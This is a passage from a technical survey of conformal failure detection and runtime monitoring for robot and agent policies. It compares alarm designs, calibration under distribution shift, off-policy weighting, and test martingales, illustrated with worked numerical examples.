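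FIPER adds up two scores, each over a recent window only. One measures how unfamiliar the camera images are to the policy, and the other measures how widely the policy's sampled actions vary. FIPER raises an alarm only when both are too high. This rule cannot produce more false alarms than either score would alone, so a limit on either score's false alarm rate also holds for the combination.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks, with 50 successful runs each for calibration, and two real ones, with ten each. One of the real tasks was folding a rope into the shape of a pretzel. They compared three kinds of threshold:

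| Threshold | Failures flagged | False-alarm rate | Average alarm time (share of the maximum run length) | Limit on false alarms proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 | Yes |
| Time-varying band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 | Yes |
| Separate percentile at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 | No |

FIPER's main results use the threshold in the last row. This threshold lets some successful runs exceed it at each step, so the chance of a false alarm grows over a whole run. The alarm catches many more failures and comes earlier, but more than a third of the successful runs also set it off.

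The false-alarm rates in the first two rows are also too high. The requested limits ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged 5.5%. One likely reason is that the test runs included successes in altered settings, which the guarantee does not cover. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful runs to train the first score and to calibrate both scores, although they note that the proof requires separate runs. Ten runs are also too few to support a limit below 9%.

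The alarm times show how far into a run the alarm went off, but not how long that was before the failure. An alarm at 30% of the maximum run length is too late if the robot dropped the object at 20%.

### Scores trained on failures

If a designer has failed runs, they can use them to improve the score even when only successful runs set the threshold. Park and colleagues did this for vision-language-action models, the neural networks that control robots from images and written instructions. They knew whether each training run had failed, but not when, so they trained the score to reach a higher maximum in failed runs than in successful ones. The training process determined which moments indicated failure.

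The reported metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs with no alarm. On tasks not used in training, it was 83% and 89% for two policies in one simulated benchmark, and 71% for a third policy in another. In two sets of tasks on a real robot arm, it was 91% and 97%.

Balanced accuracy alone doesn't show how many failures the alarm missed. A balanced accuracy of 85% could mean a detection rate of 90% with a false-alarm rate of 20%, or a detection rate of 75% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Park and colleagues averaged their results over requested false-alarm limits of 15%, 20% and 25%, which are high for an alarm that interrupts a person.

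The score took about a millisecond per step to compute. A vision-language model applied to the same runs took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate (71% compared with 84%). For a failure that develops within seconds, such as an object slipping from the gripper, only the faster monitor could leave time to act.

### Limiting both errors

A designer who calibrates an alarm on both successful and failed runs can limit false alarms and missed failures together. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, using a small network that reads the internal activity of the robot's control model. They count a detection only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. To time each failure, they had an AI model watch the videos and mark when the mistake became apparent.

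They choose the threshold with a general procedure, Learn-then-Test. In outline, it works like this:

1. List a number of candidate thresholds.
2. For each one, test on the successful runs whether the false-alarm rate could still be above the user's limit $\alpha$. Test on the failed runs whether the rate of timely detection could still be below the user's minimum $\beta$.
3. Keep only the thresholds for which the data make both possibilities unlikely, after allowing for the number of tests.
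4. Of these, use the one that detects the most failures in time. If none is left, abstain.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over calibration sets, every threshold that passes satisfies both requirements. To pass, a threshold must do well enough on the calibration runs that luck is an unlikely explanation. Suppose the limit on false alarms is 20%, $\delta$ is 10%, and a threshold produces 5 false alarms in 40 successful runs, or 12.5%. If its true rate were 20%, it would produce 5 or fewer false alarms 16% of the time. This is more than $\delta$, so the threshold fails. With 4 false alarms, the probability would be 7.6%, and the threshold would pass if it were the only candidate.

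Podolinsky and colleagues tested the procedure in 14 runs on simulated household tasks. It abstained in 4 to 7 of the runs, depending on the requirements. Whenever it returned a threshold, the false-alarm limit and the detection requirement both held on new episodes of the same tasks. On tasks missing from the calibration set, where the guarantee does not apply, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of the runs that returned a threshold, and the detection requirement held in 57% to 90%.

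For comparison, they set thresholds from the maxima of successful episodes. This method always returned a threshold but met its false-alarm limit in only 57% to 71% of the runs. Podolinsky and colleagues warn that such methods can give a false sense of safety, but the result is about what the theory predicts. The conformal limit applies to the average false-alarm rate over calibration sets, so nearly half of all thresholds can have rates above it even when the method works as intended. A user who will calibrate once and rely on the alarm for years has good reason to prefer Learn-then-Test.

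The underlying detector still misses many failures. Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, it flagged about two thirds of failures in time on familiar simulated tasks. On a real robot, it flagged 48% of failures on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones.

Limits on both errors also let the user work out what an alarm means, provided the failure rate $\pi$ is known. Podolinsky and colleagues derive a lower bound on the share of alarms that are correct:

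$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) \;\ge\; \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}.$$

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the share of silent episodes that fail, which an alarm at a probability threshold could not provide:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{silence}) \;\le\; \frac{\pi(1-\beta)}{\pi(1-\beta) + (1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}.$$

For an alarm that detects at least 80% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, the two bounds are:

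| Failure rate | Alarms that are correct | Silent episodes that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | at least 67% | at most 5.3% |
| 1% | at least 7.5% | at most 0.2% |

With a reliable policy, then, more than nine in ten alarms could be false even though the alarm meets both requirements. Episodes without an alarm are very likely to succeed, but mostly because the policy rarely fails.

### Predicting a margin

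Quantitative predictive monitoring reports more than an alarm but does not compute a probability. It applies to requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time, such as "stay at least one metre from every obstacle until you reach the goal". Each run gets a number that measures how strongly it satisfies the requirement. For the rule "always stay at least one metre from every obstacle", this number is the smallest distance to any obstacle during the run, minus one metre. It is positive if the run kept the rule and negative if the run broke it.

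This margin is an ordinary numerical outcome, so CQR can predict an interval for it from the current state, at a confidence level the user fixes, say 90%. If the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.9 metres, the robot will probably keep the rule with room to spare. If it runs from −0.3 to 0.9 metres, the outcome is uncertain. This is again the forward problem, so the user learns whether zero lies inside the 90% interval, but not the probability that the margin will be positive.

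An alarm that goes off whenever the interval reaches zero or below can miss a run that breaks the rule only if the true margin lies below the interval, which happens in at most 10% of all runs. For a single check, this is the same limit as for an alarm with a probability threshold of 0.9 and a one-sided target.

A single interval works poorly when a run can develop in several distinct ways. For example, a robot might pass an obstacle on the left with plenty of space or squeeze past on the right and touch it. One interval for both routes would range from clear failure to clear success. A 2025 extension sorts predicted trajectories into modes and computes a separate interval for each. The user can then see that the right-hand route is the risky one, though the intervals don't show how likely the robot is to take it.

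### Learned probabilities without a conformal guarantee

Other systems, such as Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' method for robot policies described earlier, report a probability but have no conformal guarantee for it. For AI agents built on language models, a designer can train a confidence estimate on whether past runs succeeded. Such estimates can be accurate, and a user can check them on new runs with a Brier score.

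The designer can also treat a learned probability like any other score and calibrate an alarm on it using successes, failures or both. This limits the alarm's error rate even if the probability is wrong, but it doesn't correct the probability. A reported 0.95 might still correspond to a true success rate of 0.8, and the reported value would then mislead a user weighing intervention against the risk of failure.

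The table compares these designs with inverse PCQR. For alarms calibrated on successes, the number of episodes is the minimum that gives a finite threshold. For the others, it is the minimum that allows the alarm to ever stay silent.

| Design | The user specifies | The system reports | Error with a limit | Episodes needed for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse PCQR with a probability threshold | Target interval and acceptable failure probability $\alpha$ | Probability of success, and an alarm | Missed failures, as a share of all episodes (at most $\alpha$, or $2\alpha$ for a two-sided target) | Any episodes of the policy, at least $2/\alpha - 1$ (or $1/\alpha - 1$ for a one-sided target) |
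| Calibration on failures (Luo and colleagues, Feldman and colleagues) | What counts as unsafe, and a miss rate $\varepsilon$ | Alarm only | Missed failures, as a share of failures | About $1/\varepsilon$ failures |
| Calibration on successes (Agia, Römer and colleagues, Park and colleagues) | False-alarm rate $\delta$ | Alarm only | False alarms, as a share of successes | At least $1/\delta - 1$ successes, more for a time-varying band |
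| Learn-then-Test (Podolinsky and colleagues) | Limits on both errors, and a confidence level | Alarm, or a refusal to certify one | False alarms, and failures missed or flagged too late | Successes and failures, with the time of each failure |
| Quantitative predictive monitoring | Temporal-logic requirement and confidence level | Interval for the margin | Margins outside the interval, as a share of all episodes | Any episodes of the policy |
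| Learned probability (Francis-Meretzki and colleagues) | What counts as success | Probability of success | None | None, but training needs both successes and failures |

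## When deployment differs from the calibration episodes

The guarantees for inverse PCQR and for the failure detectors all assume that a new episode comes from the same source as the calibration episodes. Deployment can break this assumption in several ways:

| Cause | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Other starting states | Blue goes into hard battles more often | How common each start is |
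| Changed dynamics | Red gets larger reinforcements, or a drought kills more native trees | What follows from the same state and action |
| An updated policy | The river policy treats the edges in a new order | Which actions the agent takes |
| An adversary | Red learns when Blue's advance is weakest | Whatever hurts Blue most |
| The alarms themselves | The user rescues flagged battles | Which outcomes anyone gets to see |

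In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider systems that are designed in simulators but behave differently in the real world. They also give the example of a drone swarm in which one drone deliberately ignores the shared control strategy.

The damage can be large even if the battles themselves work exactly as before. In the earlier example, Blue succeeds from 98% of easy starts and 10% of hard ones, and a model that ignores the start reports 0.804 because 20% of starts are hard. If that share rises to 60%, the success rate becomes

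$$0.4 \times 0.98 + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.452.$$

The agent still reports 0.80 because its calibration set has not changed. With an alarm level of 0.75, it raises no alarm in any battle and misses 548 failures per 1,000 battles, although the limit for that level is 250.

A model that correctly reports 0.98 for easy starts and 0.10 for hard ones would still be right if the mix of starts changed in deployment. A change in starting states makes estimates less accurate only if they were already wrong for some states. But the conformal guarantee doesn't rule out such errors, so a user can't assume the estimates will stay accurate.

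### Weighting the calibration episodes

If the user knows how the starting states have changed, the agent can correct for the change. Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each calibration episode a weight $w_i$, equal to the probability of its starting state in deployment divided by the probability in calibration. In the example, hard starts get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and easy starts get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

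Suppose the calibration set has 2,000 easy episodes with 1,960 successes and 500 hard ones with 50 successes. The weighted success rate is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1960 + 3 \times 50}{0.5 \times 2000 + 3 \times 500} = \frac{1130}{2500} = 0.452,$$

which is the new success rate.

For inverse PCQR, the agent adds up weights where it previously counted ranks. If the new episode has weight $w$ and the calibration ranks are $\alpha_i$, the calibrated CDF becomes

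$$F^{cal}_w(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,\alpha_i < \hat F(y \mid x)} w_i + \tfrac12 w}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + w}.$$

When all weights equal 1, this is the unweighted formula. If only the distribution of starting states has changed, the same weights work at every later step, because the probability of a whole episode is multiplied by the ratio of its starting state's probability in deployment to that in calibration.

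The lower bound on the probability of success also changes. Let $W$ be the total calibration weight and $W_{in}$ the part that belongs to ranks inside the target's range. The bound is

$$p^- = \frac{W_{in} - w}{W + w}.$$

It can reach 0.99 only if $W$ is at least 199 times $w$. The average calibration weight is about 1, so with 2,500 episodes the agent will always raise an alarm for a start that is more than about 12.5 times as common in deployment as in calibration. This is sensible, and the unweighted method doesn't do it because its bounds are equally narrow in every state.

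Uneven weights make the estimates noisier. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, is a standard measure of this. It is roughly the number of equally weighted episodes that would give the same precision. In the example it is 1,250, half the actual number of episodes.

Weighting requires every start that occurs in deployment to have had some chance of occurring in calibration, so it can't account for a battle with 25 Blue units, which could not have come up during calibration. It also requires the outcome from a given start to have the same distribution as before, so reweighting the starts won't help if Red's reinforcements grow.

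### Weights that are only approximately known

Users rarely know the weights exactly. They usually estimate them by training a classifier to tell deployment states from calibration states, then converting its predicted odds into a ratio of probabilities.

Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, extend predictive systems to this situation. They describe a shift using weights. Given the values of the $n$ calibration cases and the new case, but not their order, each case's weight is the probability that it is the new one. Under exchangeability, all $n+1$ weights are equal. If the weights are known, the band of predicted CDFs contains one that is calibrated, whatever the joint distribution of the data. Methods that use scores give uniform ranks, while those that use groups give auto-calibration, a stronger property. The practical formulas,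 however, require weights that depend only on the inputs.

When the weights are uncertain, the method varies each one between a lower and an upper limit and takes the widest resulting band. If there is a 95% probability that all the true weights fall within their limits, the band contains a calibrated CDF with at least 95% probability.

Letting every weight vary separately can make the range wider than necessary. Suppose a commander knows only that the share of hard starts is now between 40% and 80%. The success rate must then be between 0.28 and 0.63. The weight is between 2 and 4 for a hard start and between 0.25 and 0.75 for an easy one. With these weights, the formula for a single group and a one-sided target gives a wider range, 0.24 to 0.65, because it allows a failed hard battle to have a weight of 4 while a successful one has a weight of 2.

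Jonkers and Ziegel tested three types of predictive system on simulated data with five input variables, where only the distribution of the inputs changed. The table gives the coverage of intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes:

| Type | No weights | True weights | Estimated weights | Estimated weights with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors as scores | 83.3% | 90.7% | 91.3% | 95.3% |
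| Groups | 87.8% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 86.0% | 93.9% | 93.7% | 97.1% |

The first row is closest to inverse PCQR, which uses the model's CDF as its score instead of the prediction error. Estimated weights worked about as well as true ones here. They corrected the coverage but barely improved accuracy. In the first row, the average error of the whole predicted distribution fell only from 1.149 to 1.147.

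The second experiment used the protein shells of viruses that deliver gene therapy. An algorithm proposed new shells by favouring those with high predicted quality, so the predictions caused the shift. With 10,000 calibration cases, weighting kept coverage near or slightly above 90%, while the unweighted methods' coverage was too low. At the strongest of seven levels of selection, the effective sample size fell sharply, the bands became much wider, and two of the three weighted methods gave slightly worse forecasts. Weighting had an advantage in this experiment because the algorithm's formula gave the probability of each proposed shell, whereas a land manager has no such formula for next year's river conditions.

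### Calibrating on another policy's episodes

Suppose the manager updates the river policy and wants to reuse the old calibration episodes. Statisticians call this off-policy prediction. Let $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the old policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the same for the new policy. The river responds to an action in the same way under both, so the transition probabilities cancel and the weight of a calibration episode is

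$$\prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The manager can compute this without a model of the river, but the product can become very large or very small. After 50 steps, an episode whose ratios are all 1.1 has a weight of about 117, and one whose ratios are all 0.9 has a weight of about 0.005, so the first counts roughly 23,000 times as much as the second.

This matters more when the policies differ more. Suppose the old policy flips a fair coin between two actions at each step. If the new policy chooses the first action 55% of the time, the ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and 2,500 episodes have an effective sample size of about 1,500. If it chooses the first action 75% of the time, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. Over 50 steps, the average squared weight is then $1.25^{50}$, or about 70,000, so a handful of the 2,500 episodes would carry nearly all the weight, a problem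 researchers call the curse of horizon.

The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. A fixed priority list always takes the same action in a given state, so its episodes can't show what another action would have done. A designer who might want to reuse episodes later would have to add some randomness to the policy before collecting them.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) proposed keeping only the old episodes whose actions match a random draw at each step. The method draws each action with a probability proportional to $\pi/\pi_b$. Suppose the old policy takes action A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the new policy takes each half the time. The method then draws A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, so the kept A cases and the kept B cases each make up 16% of all cases, an even split. Drawing from the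 new policy instead would keep half of the A cases and half of the B cases, leaving A at 80%. Because the selection also changes the distribution of states, the method then corrects for that with weights.

In this example, 32% of the remaining episodes survive each decision, so about 8 of 2,500 are left after five decisions and none after 50. Zhang and colleagues tested at most five decision stages in simulation. They also used data from an experiment on a short-video platform, where the policy decided once per user whether to show a pop-up window. Four versions of the method covered 89.6% to 91.0% of outcomes at a requested level of 90%.

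In *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023) consider longer episodes, where a new episode's weight depends on actions the policy has not yet taken. For each candidate return, they therefore use an estimate of the average weight of past episodes with the same starting state and that return. They prove that errors in these estimates reduce coverage by at most half the average absolute error of the weights.

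The test was an inventory problem with horizons of 20 and 40 steps. The old policy acted at random 40% of the time and otherwise took the best action. The new policies acted at random 15% to 65% of the time. Even here the raw products are extreme. For the new policy with the least randomness, an old episode in which every one of the 40 actions was the best one has a weight of more than 100,000. Averaging the weights over episodes with the same return reduces the noise.

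At horizon 20, the conformal intervals kept the requested 90% coverage. With a standard CQR score, they were wider than necessary because they stayed centred on the old policy's returns. Correcting each end separately let the intervals move toward the new policy's returns and shortened them. At horizon 40, an importance-sampling method without conformal calibration reached 90% coverage only when the two policies were nearly the same.

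Gan and colleagues' 2025 method for infinite horizons avoids long products by multiplying only the ratios within a segment of $k$ steps and drawing the rest of the return from a learned model. With $k = 5$, ratios of 1.1 multiply to about 1.6, compared with about 117 over 50 steps. However, errors in the learned model now affect the coverage. In their bound, the term for this error shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^{k/2}$, where $\gamma$ is the per-step discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.8$, increasing $k$ from 1 to 5 reduces this term by about a third.

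Coverage was close to 90% for every value of $k$ tested, from 1 to 5, with wider intervals at larger $k$. The policy changes were small, though. In Mountain Car, the old policy followed learned behaviour 30% of the time and the new one 20%. For a river programme with 50 steps, the method would replace known returns with partly modelled ones.

### Allowing for any shift up to a certain size

Robust methods require only a limit on how much changed, whereas weighting requires the user to know what changed. One way to measure the size of the change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance between the distributions of calibration and deployment episodes is at most $\epsilon$, the probability of any event is at most $\epsilon$ higher in deployment than in calibration.

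A missed failure is such an event, so if missed failures make up at most $\alpha$ of all episodes under calibration conditions, they make up at most $\alpha + \epsilon$ in deployment. To keep the limit at $\alpha$, the user must calibrate the alarm for $\alpha - \epsilon$.

If a manager with a one-sided target accepts 5% missed failures and allows for a shift of 4 percentage points, the alarm level must rise from 0.95 to 0.99, and the minimum number of calibration episodes from 19 to 99. If the allowance reaches 5 points, the alarm must go off every time. A contract at 0.99 can therefore allow for a shift of less than one point, but going from 20% to 60% hard starts is a shift of 40 points.

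Zhao and colleagues apply this principle to requirements written in temporal logic. They predict a lower bound on the margin by which a run will satisfy its requirement, then lower that bound further to allow for the shift. Their bound also becomes useless once $\epsilon$ reaches the accepted failure rate.

One test of robust conformal prediction used a simulated swarm of five drones flying past 14 obstacles. The drones had a reference speed of 6 in the calibration flights and 5.9 in the test flights. This change of less than 2% produced an estimated shift of 0.172 in the prediction errors. To guarantee 80% coverage, the method therefore had to calibrate for about 97%. Over 50 repetitions with 500 calibration flights each, ordinary conformal prediction covered less than 80% of test flights, while the robust version's coverage was centred above 80%.

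Two other versions of the method identify which part of a requirement is at risk. They were conservative enough to reach 80% without any adjustment for the shift.

$\epsilon$ is hard to choose. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 500 flights under the new conditions to check their theory, but a user who had 500 such flights could calibrate on them instead. Without them, the user has to judge how wrong the simulator might be, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that judgement. The guarantee has the advantage of covering changed dynamics and adversaries as well as new starting states, as long as the total shift stays within $\epsilon$.

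### What interventions do to the data

When a user rescues an episode, the record doesn't show what the policy would have earned alone, so a deployed system's records are a biased source of new calibration episodes. This bias can get worse as users get better at responding to alarms.

Take an agent with accurate estimates and an alarm level of 0.9, and suppose its user rescues every flagged battle. In 1,000 battles with the original mix of starts, 784 of the 800 easy battles succeed alone and all 200 hard ones end in a rescue. There are two tempting ways to recalibrate, and both go wrong:

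- **Counting rescues as successes.** Hard starts now appear to succeed every time. A recalibrated agent stops flagging them, and about 180 of the next 200 hard battles fail.
- **Leaving out the rescued battles.** Only easy starts remain. A model that ignores the start would report 0.98 for every battle, although the true success rate without help is still 0.804.

One remedy is to leave a random share of flagged battles alone. If the user skips 10% of the rescues, about 20 hard battles run to the end and about 2 succeed. Giving each of the 20 a weight of 10 restores the correct success rate of 10%. This is off-policy weighting with a single decision per episode, so the weights stay moderate. But it allows 18 failures per 1,000 battles, which few users would accept if failures are serious. The alternative is to copy flagged states into a simulator and let the policy continue there, but then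 the results depend on how realistic the simulator is.

Interventions can also change later episodes, as when Feldman and colleagues banned a drone from a region and the crashes moved elsewhere.

Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, address a version of this problem for teams of robots. Each robot's controller uses a safety margin to allow for prediction errors, and the margin comes from conformal calibration. Changing the margin changes how the robots move, which changes the errors. Their method proceeds in rounds:

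1. Run a batch of missions with the current margin.
2. Give each mission one score based on the robots' largest errors, and take a high quantile $q$ of these scores. Robots within a mission affect each other, so each mission counts as one case however many robots it has.
3. Choose a new margin that is at least $q$ plus $\kappa$ times the size of the change in the margin.

The number $\kappa$ is a proven limit on how much a mission's score can rise per unit of change in the margin. Suppose the current margin is 1.5, $q$ is 1.0 and $\kappa$ is 0.324. Reducing the margin by 0.5, to 1.0, could raise the errors to 1.16, which is more than the new margin. The lowest margin $r$ that the rule allows is the solution of $r = 1.0 + 0.324\,(1.5 - r)$, about 1.12. If no margin satisfies the rule, the robots return to a cautious initial margin, which is assumed to be safe.

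Cherenson and Panagou tested this on six simulated drones, three light and three heavy, carrying a load together in five rounds of 500 missions. They aimed to keep at least 90% of missions within the margin, with 95% confidence over calibration data. Final coverage was 99.93% for the light drones and 96.11% for the heavy ones. Coverage this far above 90% suggests that allowing for the worst case made the margins larger than necessary.

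The derivation of $\kappa$ depends on knowing the controllers' equations and having limits on the unknown forces. Nobody has comparable equations for a commander who starts to trust or ignore an alarm. The method therefore suits automatic updates better than human interventions.

### Testing the assumption during deployment

A user can also monitor whether the calibration still holds. After each episode, the user evaluates the calibrated CDF at the observed return, then adds the episode to the calibration set. With a random $\tau$, these values are uniform and independent as long as the episodes are exchangeable. If the values start to cluster, that suggests the episodes are no longer exchangeable.

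A conformal test martingale turns this into a running test by betting against uniformity. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after every episode by a factor that depends on the new value. The factor must average 1 when the values are uniform, which makes the bet fair. If the values are uniform, the probability that the capital *ever* reaches 100 is at most 1%.

In the battle example with a one-sided target, if the model ignores the start, failures get the lowest 19.6% of the calibrated values. A monitor could multiply its capital by 2.8 when a value is in this range and by 0.56 otherwise. Once 60% of starts are hard, 54.8% of the values are in this range, and the capital typically grows by about 35% per battle. Starting from 1, it reaches 100 after about 15 battles, of which about 8 are failures.

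Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. If the share of hard starts rises only from 20% to 25%, the success rate falls to 0.76, and even the best possible bet would need about 790 battles to detect the change. In practice it would need more, because the new battles gradually enter the calibration set and make the shift look normal. Keeping the calibration set fixed avoids this, but an unlucky set makes the values slightly uneven from the start, so a long enough test will eventually raise a false alarm.

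A monitor also loses capital while nothing is wrong. After 100 ordinary battles, the bet described above would have almost nothing left and would react far too slowly to a real change. Practical versions therefore start again whenever the capital falls below 1. Restarting keeps the delay short but weakens the guarantee. With a threshold of 100, a monitor that never restarts has a 1% chance of ever giving a false signal, while one that restarts is only guaranteed to run for at least 100 episodes on average before its first.

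An ordinary test martingale reacts to every shift, including one that the weights already correct. Weighted versions, which appeared in 2025, use the weights to compute the p-values. If the weights of 3 and 0.5 are right, the p-values stay uniform even when 60% of starts are hard, so a signal suggests a shift that the weights don't cover, such as larger reinforcements for Red.

Interventions also interfere with the test. A rescued battle has no return to check, and the remaining battles succeed unusually often, so their values would not be uniform even without a shift. A monitor can instead test the starting states, which are always visible. In the example, betting on whether each start is hard would detect the change to 60% after about 12 battles, without waiting for any of them to end. This test would not detect growth in Red's reinforcements.

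Neither test can detect a change in time to protect the first episodes after it, and detecting the change doesn't correct the estimates. The user then needs new calibration episodes, at least 199 for a two-sided interval with 0.99 coverage, and the policy has to complete each of them without help.
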